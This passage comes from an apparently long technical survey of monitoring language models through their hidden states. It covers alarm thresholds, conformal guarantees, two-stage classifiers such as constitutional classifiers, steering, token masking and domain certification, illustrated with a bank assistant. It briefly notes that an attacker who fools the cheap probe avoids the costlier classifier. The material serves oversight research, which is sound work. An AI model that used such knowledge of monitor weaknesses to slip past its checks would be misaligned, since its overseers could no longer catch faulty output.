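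With the 4B model, a probe trained to find the failing step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs, although it had access to the whole completed trace. Averaging five such probes beat the rule with one of two ways of weighting the training loss, but with the other the difference was indistinguishable from zero. With the 8B model, the researchers tested only one type of probe for this task, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

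The labels may be partly to blame. They come from 4 to 16 continuations at each point tested, so chance can move the labelled step, and nobody knows how well a perfect detector would score against them. The hidden states may also have been taken slightly too early in some steps. A search that used continuations instead of a probe came within two steps of the labelled step in 80% of traces, after testing an average of 6.6 points per trace. The 80% figure is optimistic because the search reused the success rates that had produced the labels. A live system would have to generate several full continuations at every point it tested.

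## Choosing a threshold and responding to an alarm

An operator has to decide how high a detector's score should be to set off an alarm and how the system should respond. These decisions depend on each other because a false alarm that delays an answer by a second is easier to tolerate than one that deletes it.

Take again a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and suppose that 2% of the bank assistant's 10,000 responses are faulty. The detector flags 160 of the 200 faulty responses and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones, so only about one alarm in four is right. If $\pi$ is the share of responses that are faulty, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

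$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

At the same recall, the bank would need a false positive rate of 1.6% for half of its alarms to be correct, and 0.18% for nine in ten to be correct.

If the system withholds every flagged response, the bank avoids 160 faulty answers and loses 490 good ones. That is worth doing only if a faulty answer does at least three times as much harm as a good one does good. The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single response. Let $p$ be the probability that it is faulty, $B$ the benefit of acting on a faulty response and $C$ the cost of acting on a sound one. Acting pays when

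$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If the benefit is nine times the cost, the threshold is 0.1, and if they are equal, it is 0.5. One detector can therefore have several thresholds. The bank might add a link to its help page at 0.1 and refuse to answer only at 0.5. But these thresholds work only if $p$ is an accurate probability, and a probe's raw score often isn't, especially if its training data contained a far higher proportion of errors than live traffic does.

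When a monitor scores every token, even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a long response. If each token of a sound response has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, the monitor will flag a sound 500-token response $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%, of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require a per-token rate of about 0.01%. Real token scores aren't independent, so it is safer to set the threshold using the highest score in each complete response, with responses as long as those users get.

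### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a ranking of past scores into a guarantee about the next one. To limit false alarms, the developer collects $n$ sound responses, chooses a permitted false positive rate $\alpha$, and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 199 responses and a permitted rate of 5%, $k$ is 190. If the next sound response comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. For a rate of 0.18%, the bank would need about 550 sound responses, because with fewer, $k$ would be larger than the number of responses.

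The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new responses together would not change their joint probabilities. A new product, a reworded instruction or a group of users trying to break the system can violate this assumption. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it but would catch only about 5% of the faults.

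Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, use a related rule to give warnings before the model writes anything. A linear probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and predicts what the model will eventually do, such as refuse the request or break a required format. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability of the probe's preferred prediction for validation case $i$, they look for the lowest threshold $q$ that satisfies

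$$\frac{\text{number of correct predictions with } \hat p_i \ge q}{\text{number of predictions with } \hat p_i \ge q} \ge 0.9$$

When the probe's probability is below the threshold, the system makes no prediction and the model continues as usual. Suppose 50 validation cases have a probability of at least 0.8, and the probe is right about 46 of them, or 92%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 adds 30 cases, of which the probe gets 25 right, so its accuracy falls to 71 out of 80, or 89%. If that is too low, the threshold has to stay above 0.7, and the system makes no prediction for many of the 30 extra cases.

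The probe was confident enough to make a prediction much more often on some datasets than on others. It predicted whether the model would refuse for 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests, but for only about 15% of one set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Over 90% of these predictions were right. When used to predict whether the output would break a required JSON format, the probe made no predictions on one of three datasets and was only 84% accurate on another.

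A shortfall like this isn't surprising. The rule takes the lowest threshold that reaches 90% on the validation data, which tends to select thresholds that reached 90% partly by luck, and it has no correction like the $n+1$ in the formula for $k$. Ashok and May describe their predictions as provably reliable, but the theorem they cite is about how often a set of predicted labels contains the right one across all cases, and doesn't guarantee accuracy on the cases that pass this rule.

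The probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. A threshold can't fix an uninformative score, but it can stop the system from raising alarms based on one, which is still better than raising them at random.

### Two-stage monitors

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Adding a second check can remove false alarms while missing fewer faults. Suppose a probe that takes little compute has a low threshold, so it catches 95% of the faults and flags 10% of the sound responses. Of the 10,000 responses, it sends 1,170 to a second check that takes more compute, and 190 of these are faulty. If the second check has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% on the responses it receives, the system produces 152 true alarms and 49 false ones. About three in four alarms are then correct, compared with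 about one in four for a detector that has the second check's recall and false positive rate but runs alone.

This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both flag unusual product names as errors, the second will confirm most of the first's false alarms. A fault that the probe misses never reaches the second check, and the probes that Cheang and colleagues tested often missed confident errors based on strong associations.

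Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, measured the savings at Anthropic for a different task, detecting prompts that seek help with biological weapons. They calculate the cost on harmless prompts, since these make up nearly all traffic:

$$\text{cost} = \text{cost}_1 + f \cdot \text{cost}_2$$

where $f$ is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. In their illustrative figures (the real ones are confidential), a probe adds 0.1% to the cost of running the main model. The second stage is a classifier as large as the main model, so it adds 100% if it reads everything. If it reads only 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 0.1% + 5%, or 5.1%. They report savings of more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in detection.

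Their best cheap probe also reduces the damage from isolated high scores. It keeps a moving average $e_t$ of the token scores $s_t$ and uses the highest value that the average reaches:

$$e_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1}$$

One token with a score of 1 among tokens with scores of 0 raises the running average to 0.5, and two in a row raise it to 0.75. At a threshold of 0.6, a single stray token can't cause an alarm. Averaging over the whole prompt would also smooth out stray scores, but a probe that did this performed worse than the smallest classifier tested. A short harmful passage hardly changes the average of a long prompt.

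Cunningham and colleagues compared the detectors only at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because performance at higher rates doesn't matter in production. An ordinary AUROC includes those higher rates, so a bank choosing between detectors would benefit from limiting its comparison in the same way. The two-stage system sometimes beat the large classifier alone, apparently because the probe removed harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. But nobody attacked these detectors directly, and an attacker who fools the probe doesn't have to fool the classifier.

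### What each response costs

The operator has several possible responses to an alarm:

| Response | Fault it suits best | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | Either, if a faulty answer does serious harm | The rest of a good answer |
| Refuse the request | Off-domain | A good answer |
| Send the case to another model or a person | Either | Time and money, but usually not the answer |
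| Retrieve evidence and answer again | Unreliable, if a source exists | Delay, and sometimes a worse answer |
| Ask for help partway through | Unreliable reasoning | A right answer may become wrong |
| Mask tokens | Wrong script | A legitimate foreign word or name |
| Steer hidden states | Off-domain, if a refusal is enough | A good answer, or damage to it |

Stopping the answer is the bluntest response. Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B's answers, which removed 83% of the wrong ones but also 55% of the right ones. Refusing makes more sense for an off-domain request, because the bank doesn't want the assistant to answer it at all. Refusing a proper question because the assistant is unsure leaves the customer without an answer.

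Sending a flagged case to staff or another model avoids throwing away good answers. With the detector from the first example, bank staff would have to read 650 responses, 490 of which would be fine. Another model is cheaper than staff, but it helps only if it has information that the first model lacks or makes different mistakes.

Retrieval helps when the model lacks or misremembers a fact. In the Scientist QA experiments, adding both scientists' profiles to every prompt removed nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors, with no alarm involved. If the bank's help page is short enough to include in every prompt, the bank may not need an alarm to decide when to retrieve it. Retrieval does little for off-domain output, though, because accurate investment advice is still off-domain.

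### Asking for help

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tested a milder response on maths problems. The system periodically pauses a model and has it write several questions about its partial solution. A probe compares the hidden states before and after each question and predicts how often the finished solution would be right. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the system sends the question with the highest prediction to a teacher model. The first model then rewrites the current step using the teacher's reply.

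The more selective version also used a separate model that grades reasoning steps. It intervened in 14% of 3,839 cases. The model's usual answer was wrong in 51.4% of those interventions, so the precision was twice that of the bank's detector. Yet average accuracy in these cases rose by only 0.22 percentage points.

The reported figures explain why. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 points where the model had been wrong and fell by 7.4 points where it had been right. If $P$ is the precision, $g$ the average gain on wrong answers and $h$ the average loss on right ones, the overall change is

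$$\Delta = P g - (1-P)h$$

When $g$ and $h$ are equal, the intervention helps only if more than half of the alarms are right. If only one in four is right, the same gain and loss would lower accuracy by 3.7 points. In the version that paused at fixed intervals and relied on the probe alone, only 29.7% of interventions were on wrong answers, and accuracy in those cases fell by 1.31 points.

Some of this movement would probably happen without a teacher, since another attempt can only help on problems the model always gets wrong and only hurt on those it always gets right. The reported gains and losses don't separate this effect from the value of the reply. The teacher was also usually the same model as the student, so it had no extra knowledge. When Luo and colleagues gave their smallest model a much larger teacher, the selective version improved slightly, but asking on a fixed schedule did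 worse than having the small model answer its own questions. A bank employee who can look up the customer's account would be a better source of help than either teacher, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Masking tokens in the wrong language

A system can sometimes control an answer's language, which is one part of its domain, one token at a time. Multilingual models occasionally switch language by mistake, for example by putting a Chinese word in a Hebrew sentence. Researchers call this language confusion.

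Banning every token outside the user's language would also ban "Python" and "iPhone" from a Korean answer. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a small network that reads the model's final hidden state and predicts which groups of tokens are acceptable at each step. The four groups are Chinese and Japanese characters, Latin script, symbols, and everything else. If the model might pick a token from an unacceptable group, the system excludes that group.

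The training labels come from the model's own predictions, with one correction. If $e_i$ is the output matrix's row for token $i$ and $h$ is the final hidden state, the token's logit is

$$z_i = e_i \cdot h = \|e_i\|\,\|h\|\cos(e_i, h)$$

A token with a long vector can therefore get a high logit even if it points in a less suitable direction. If $\|h\|$ is 1, a token with length 2 and cosine 0.5 has a logit of 1.0 and ranks above a token with length 1 and cosine 0.8. Dividing each logit by $\|e_i\|$ reverses the order. This matters because tokens from widely used languages tend to have longer vectors. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of the Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the longest 5% of the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens in the "everything else" group.

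On a translation test, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-30B-A3B's responses with stray Latin characters from 4.4% to 0.4%, and the share with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 1.0% to 0.0%. Masking works well here because a good alternative is nearly always available. At points where Qwen3-8B might switch language, the wrong-language token ranked first 57% of the time, but a token in the right language ranked in the top three 99% of the time.

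Zhang and colleagues report no loss in task performance, and the gate has rules that limit the harm from a mistake. For instance, it always allows the script of the previous word, and it does nothing if none of the model's likely next tokens are in an accepted group. But the gate only distinguishes scripts, so it can't stop a Portuguese answer from turning into English, because both use Latin letters.

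Masking can't enforce a subject, because a token's subject, unlike its script, depends on the words around it. The bank's assistant needs "shares" to write "a partner who shares your account", and "buy" to explain a charge for a purchase abroad. A fixed mask has to allow every token that some permitted answer needs, and those same tokens can form a forbidden answer.

Even a complete answer may not be enough to tell whether it is off-domain without the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is a good reply if the user asked how often a tax report is due, but off-domain if the user asked how often to shower. A mask that changed with the context could in theory keep an answer on its subject, but it would need a detector that could identify at every step which words lead away from that subject. The mask would add little to a detector that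 good.

### Finding and editing the neurons behind language confusion

The gate reads only the last hidden state. The closest evidence that reading earlier layers can reduce off-domain tokens comes from *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025). The paper studies Llama 3 8B, which often replies in English to questions in other languages.

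One study used the tuned lens to list the ten most likely tokens at each layer, just before the model switched language. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the answer came out in the right language. Tokens in the user's language overtook them in the last few layers, but only in the correct answers.

To find the neurons responsible, Nie and colleagues measured how much each one raised the log probability of the token at the switch. If $r$ is the residual stream after attention, $v$ is what the neuron adds and $w$ is the token, its importance is

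$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid r + v) - \log p(w \mid r)$$

Most of the important neurons were in the final layers. The researchers tried three ways of choosing 100 neurons and set the chosen ones to zero. The best way used a second copy of the model that someone had already trained on conversations in many languages, and chose the neurons whose importance was much lower in that copy. These are the shares of lines in the right language, averaged over 14 languages other than English:

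| Version of Llama 3 8B | Lines in the right language |
|---|---|
| Original | 35.7% |
| Without the neurons most often important | 35.8% |
| Without the neurons with the highest total importance | 67.1% |
| Without the neurons that lost most importance in the multilingual copy | 77.8% |
| The multilingual copy itself | about 98% |

The first selection, which didn't help, serves as a control because it shows that switching off just any 100 important neurons isn't enough. The best selection also worked on questions from a different source. It lowered accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test only slightly, from 46.4% to 44.9%.

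Nie and colleagues say that the edit matches multilingual training for most languages, but their figures don't support this. The edited model came within five points of the multilingual copy in only three of the 14 languages. In Korean it wrote 40% of lines in the right language, compared with 100% for the copy. The best selection also requires that copy, and an operator who already has it would usually do better to deploy it. (Nie and colleagues point out that it sometimes adds stray formatting, such as HTML tags.)

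A more basic limit of the experiment, as evidence for monitoring, is that no alarm triggers the edit. Reading the layers helped the researchers decide where to edit, but the edit is always on, like DoLa's contrast between layers. The result also may not extend from languages to subjects. Llama seems to determine the language of an answer in its last few layers, but it probably determines the subject much earlier, often from the prompt, so switching off neurons near the output is unlikely to stop a bank's assistant from giving advice about shares.

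### Steering only when a condition is met

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model runs. A direction that produces refusals would make a model refuse everything if it were always on. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a condition. Their method compares the hidden state $h$ with a condition vector $c$, and adds the refusal vector $v$ only if the similarity passes a threshold $\theta$:

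$$h' = h + f\,\alpha\,v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the refusal vector $v$. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$ and $c = (1, 0)$, the part along $c$ is $(3, 0)$, and its cosine similarity with $h$ is 3/5, or 0.6. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the condition holds, and with $v = (0, 1)$ and $\alpha = 2$ the state becomes $(3, 6)$. Once the condition holds, the system keeps adding the refusal vector for the rest of the answer.

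The refusal vector comes from 100 ordinary instructions, each followed by typical openings of a refusal and of a helpful reply. It is the main direction separating the hidden states of the two kinds of opening. The condition vector comes from contrasting prompts in the same way, and a search over layers and thresholds finds where it works best. The threshold comparison can also be reversed, which allows rules such as "if input is not about legal advice, then refuse". A bank could use such a rule for its own permitted subjects.

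This response is natural for an off-domain request, because the bank only wants the request refused. It doesn't make the answers that are allowed through more accurate. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the method correctly lets a small Qwen model answer a question about countries that use the euro, but the model's list starts with the European Union, which is not a country.

A simpler alternative to steering is to send a fixed refusal when the system detects the condition, leaving the hidden states alone. This guarantees a refusal, whereas a steered model might answer anyway. Steering could still be worthwhile if the bank wants a refusal that fits the conversation. With either method, the user loses a good answer when the alarm is false.

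Most of the topic monitors described earlier lack even this kind of link between detection and action. The experiments with TopicScope, kNNGuard and transitions between layers measured only detection. Delcourt and colleagues did act on their probe's output, but they counted rejected exam questions rather than changing text as a model wrote it. A controlled trial would run the same conversations with the monitor, without it, and with random alarms at the same rate. People who didn't know which version they were reading would then count the off-domain passages and the good answers lost.

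### When a detector can't repair the answer

Detecting a fault may not help to correct it. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, using models that write code by diffusion. These models start with partly masked text and fill it in over several steps, so a warning can arrive while many parts of the program can still change.

Their probe is the same kind that Lee, Seo and Lim used. Its direction runs from the average hidden state of programs that fail their tests to the average for programs that pass. In comparisons between attempts at the same problem, its peak AUROC ranged from roughly 0.68 to 0.82 across six models. It still scored 0.67 on DiffuCoder when the passing and failing programs differed only by a small edit, such as `<` in place of `<=`. In a separate comparison on 19 problems, the probe scored 0.842 on DiffuCoder, but the model's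 own token entropy scored 0.838.

Miglani and colleagues then added the probe's direction to DiffuCoder's hidden states at every step. Out of 30 tasks, the number solved was:

| Change to the hidden states | All positions | Only positions still masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 |
| Towards passing | 14 | 15 |
| Towards failing | 5 | 10 |
| A random direction | 15 | 16 |

Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but an earlier test gave no sign of one either. In that test, the pass rate fell from 43.3% to 38.8% with steering towards passing, and to 42.9% with steering in random directions. Miglani and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026 with similar findings, one on hallucinations and one on clinical triage.

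A verdict of "wrong" may be too general to guide a repair. One program may need `<=` instead of `<`, while another needs a different algorithm, and a direction averaged over many failures contains neither fix. Language confusion is easier to correct because steering towards the user's language helps in every case. Steering also reduced invented transcripts in Whisper, where the right output for silence is always an empty transcript. Steering therefore looks most promising when a single response suits every flagged case, which is true of refusing an off-domain request but not of correcting a wrong answer.

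### Methods that need no hidden-state monitor

An operator can also restrict the model before deployment. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* compares several ways of doing this, from instructions in the prompt to preference learning, on three families of models. Fine-tuning outperformed the other methods only when the examples of irrelevant requests were varied. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model so that unwanted requests disrupt the hidden states that would lead to an answer, did quite well with less varied examples.

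A bank that can collect requests about tax, travel, poetry and so on should probably try fine-tuning before it builds a monitor. A fine-tuned model needs no extra check while it runs and has no alarm threshold to set. But the bank can't make the model stricter or more lenient without training it again, and when the model wrongly refuses a question, there is no score to show how close the decision was.

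Domain certification offers a mathematical limit on what the system will write. The method that Emde and colleagues propose, VALID, turns their length-adjusted comparison of a general model $L$ with a small in-domain guide model $G$ into a rule for accepting answers. The general model writes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$, and the system accepts the answer only if

$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

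The developer chooses $k$. If the answer fails, the system tries again, up to $T$ times in total, and then declines. On any one attempt, the chance of producing an acceptable answer $y$ is $L(y \mid x)$, which the rule limits to $2^{kN}G(y)$. Adding up the attempts gives a bound for the whole system $M$:

$$M(y \mid x) \le T\, 2^{kN} G(y)$$

The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so the bound is the same for every prompt, including one designed to trick the model. Suppose $k$ is 3, $T$ is 1 and an answer has ten tokens. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, the chance of that answer is at most $(8 \times 0.01)^{10}$, or about 1 in 100 billion. If the answer is in-domain and the guide gives each token a probability of 0.1, the bound is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, which hardly restricts the answer.

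In a test with medical questions as the domain, Emde and colleagues could limit the probability of every non-medical answer in their test set to $10^{-5}$, but the system then also rejected 15% of the medical answers. A looser setting, chosen only to separate the two kinds of answer, rejected 99% of the non-medical answers and 1% of the medical ones. The guarantee therefore accounts for most of the medical answers rejected at the stricter setting. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with a limit of $10^{-5}$, and to 47.7% with a limit of $10^{-10}$.

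The limit applies to each forbidden answer separately. For a set of 1,000 forbidden answers, the limit on the chance of producing any answer from the set is 1,000 times higher. The overall rate of off-domain responses could therefore exceed one in 100,000, because there are far more possible off-domain answers than anyone can list. The medical test may also be easier than a bank's problem, since general-knowledge answers differ more from medical research than advice about shares does from advice about savings.

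VALID needs the complete answer before it can accept it, so the bank couldn't show the text as the model generates it. The guide is also so small that Emde and colleagues expect it usually can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. It could easily accept "Your new card is already active when it arrives", which is on the right subject but false.
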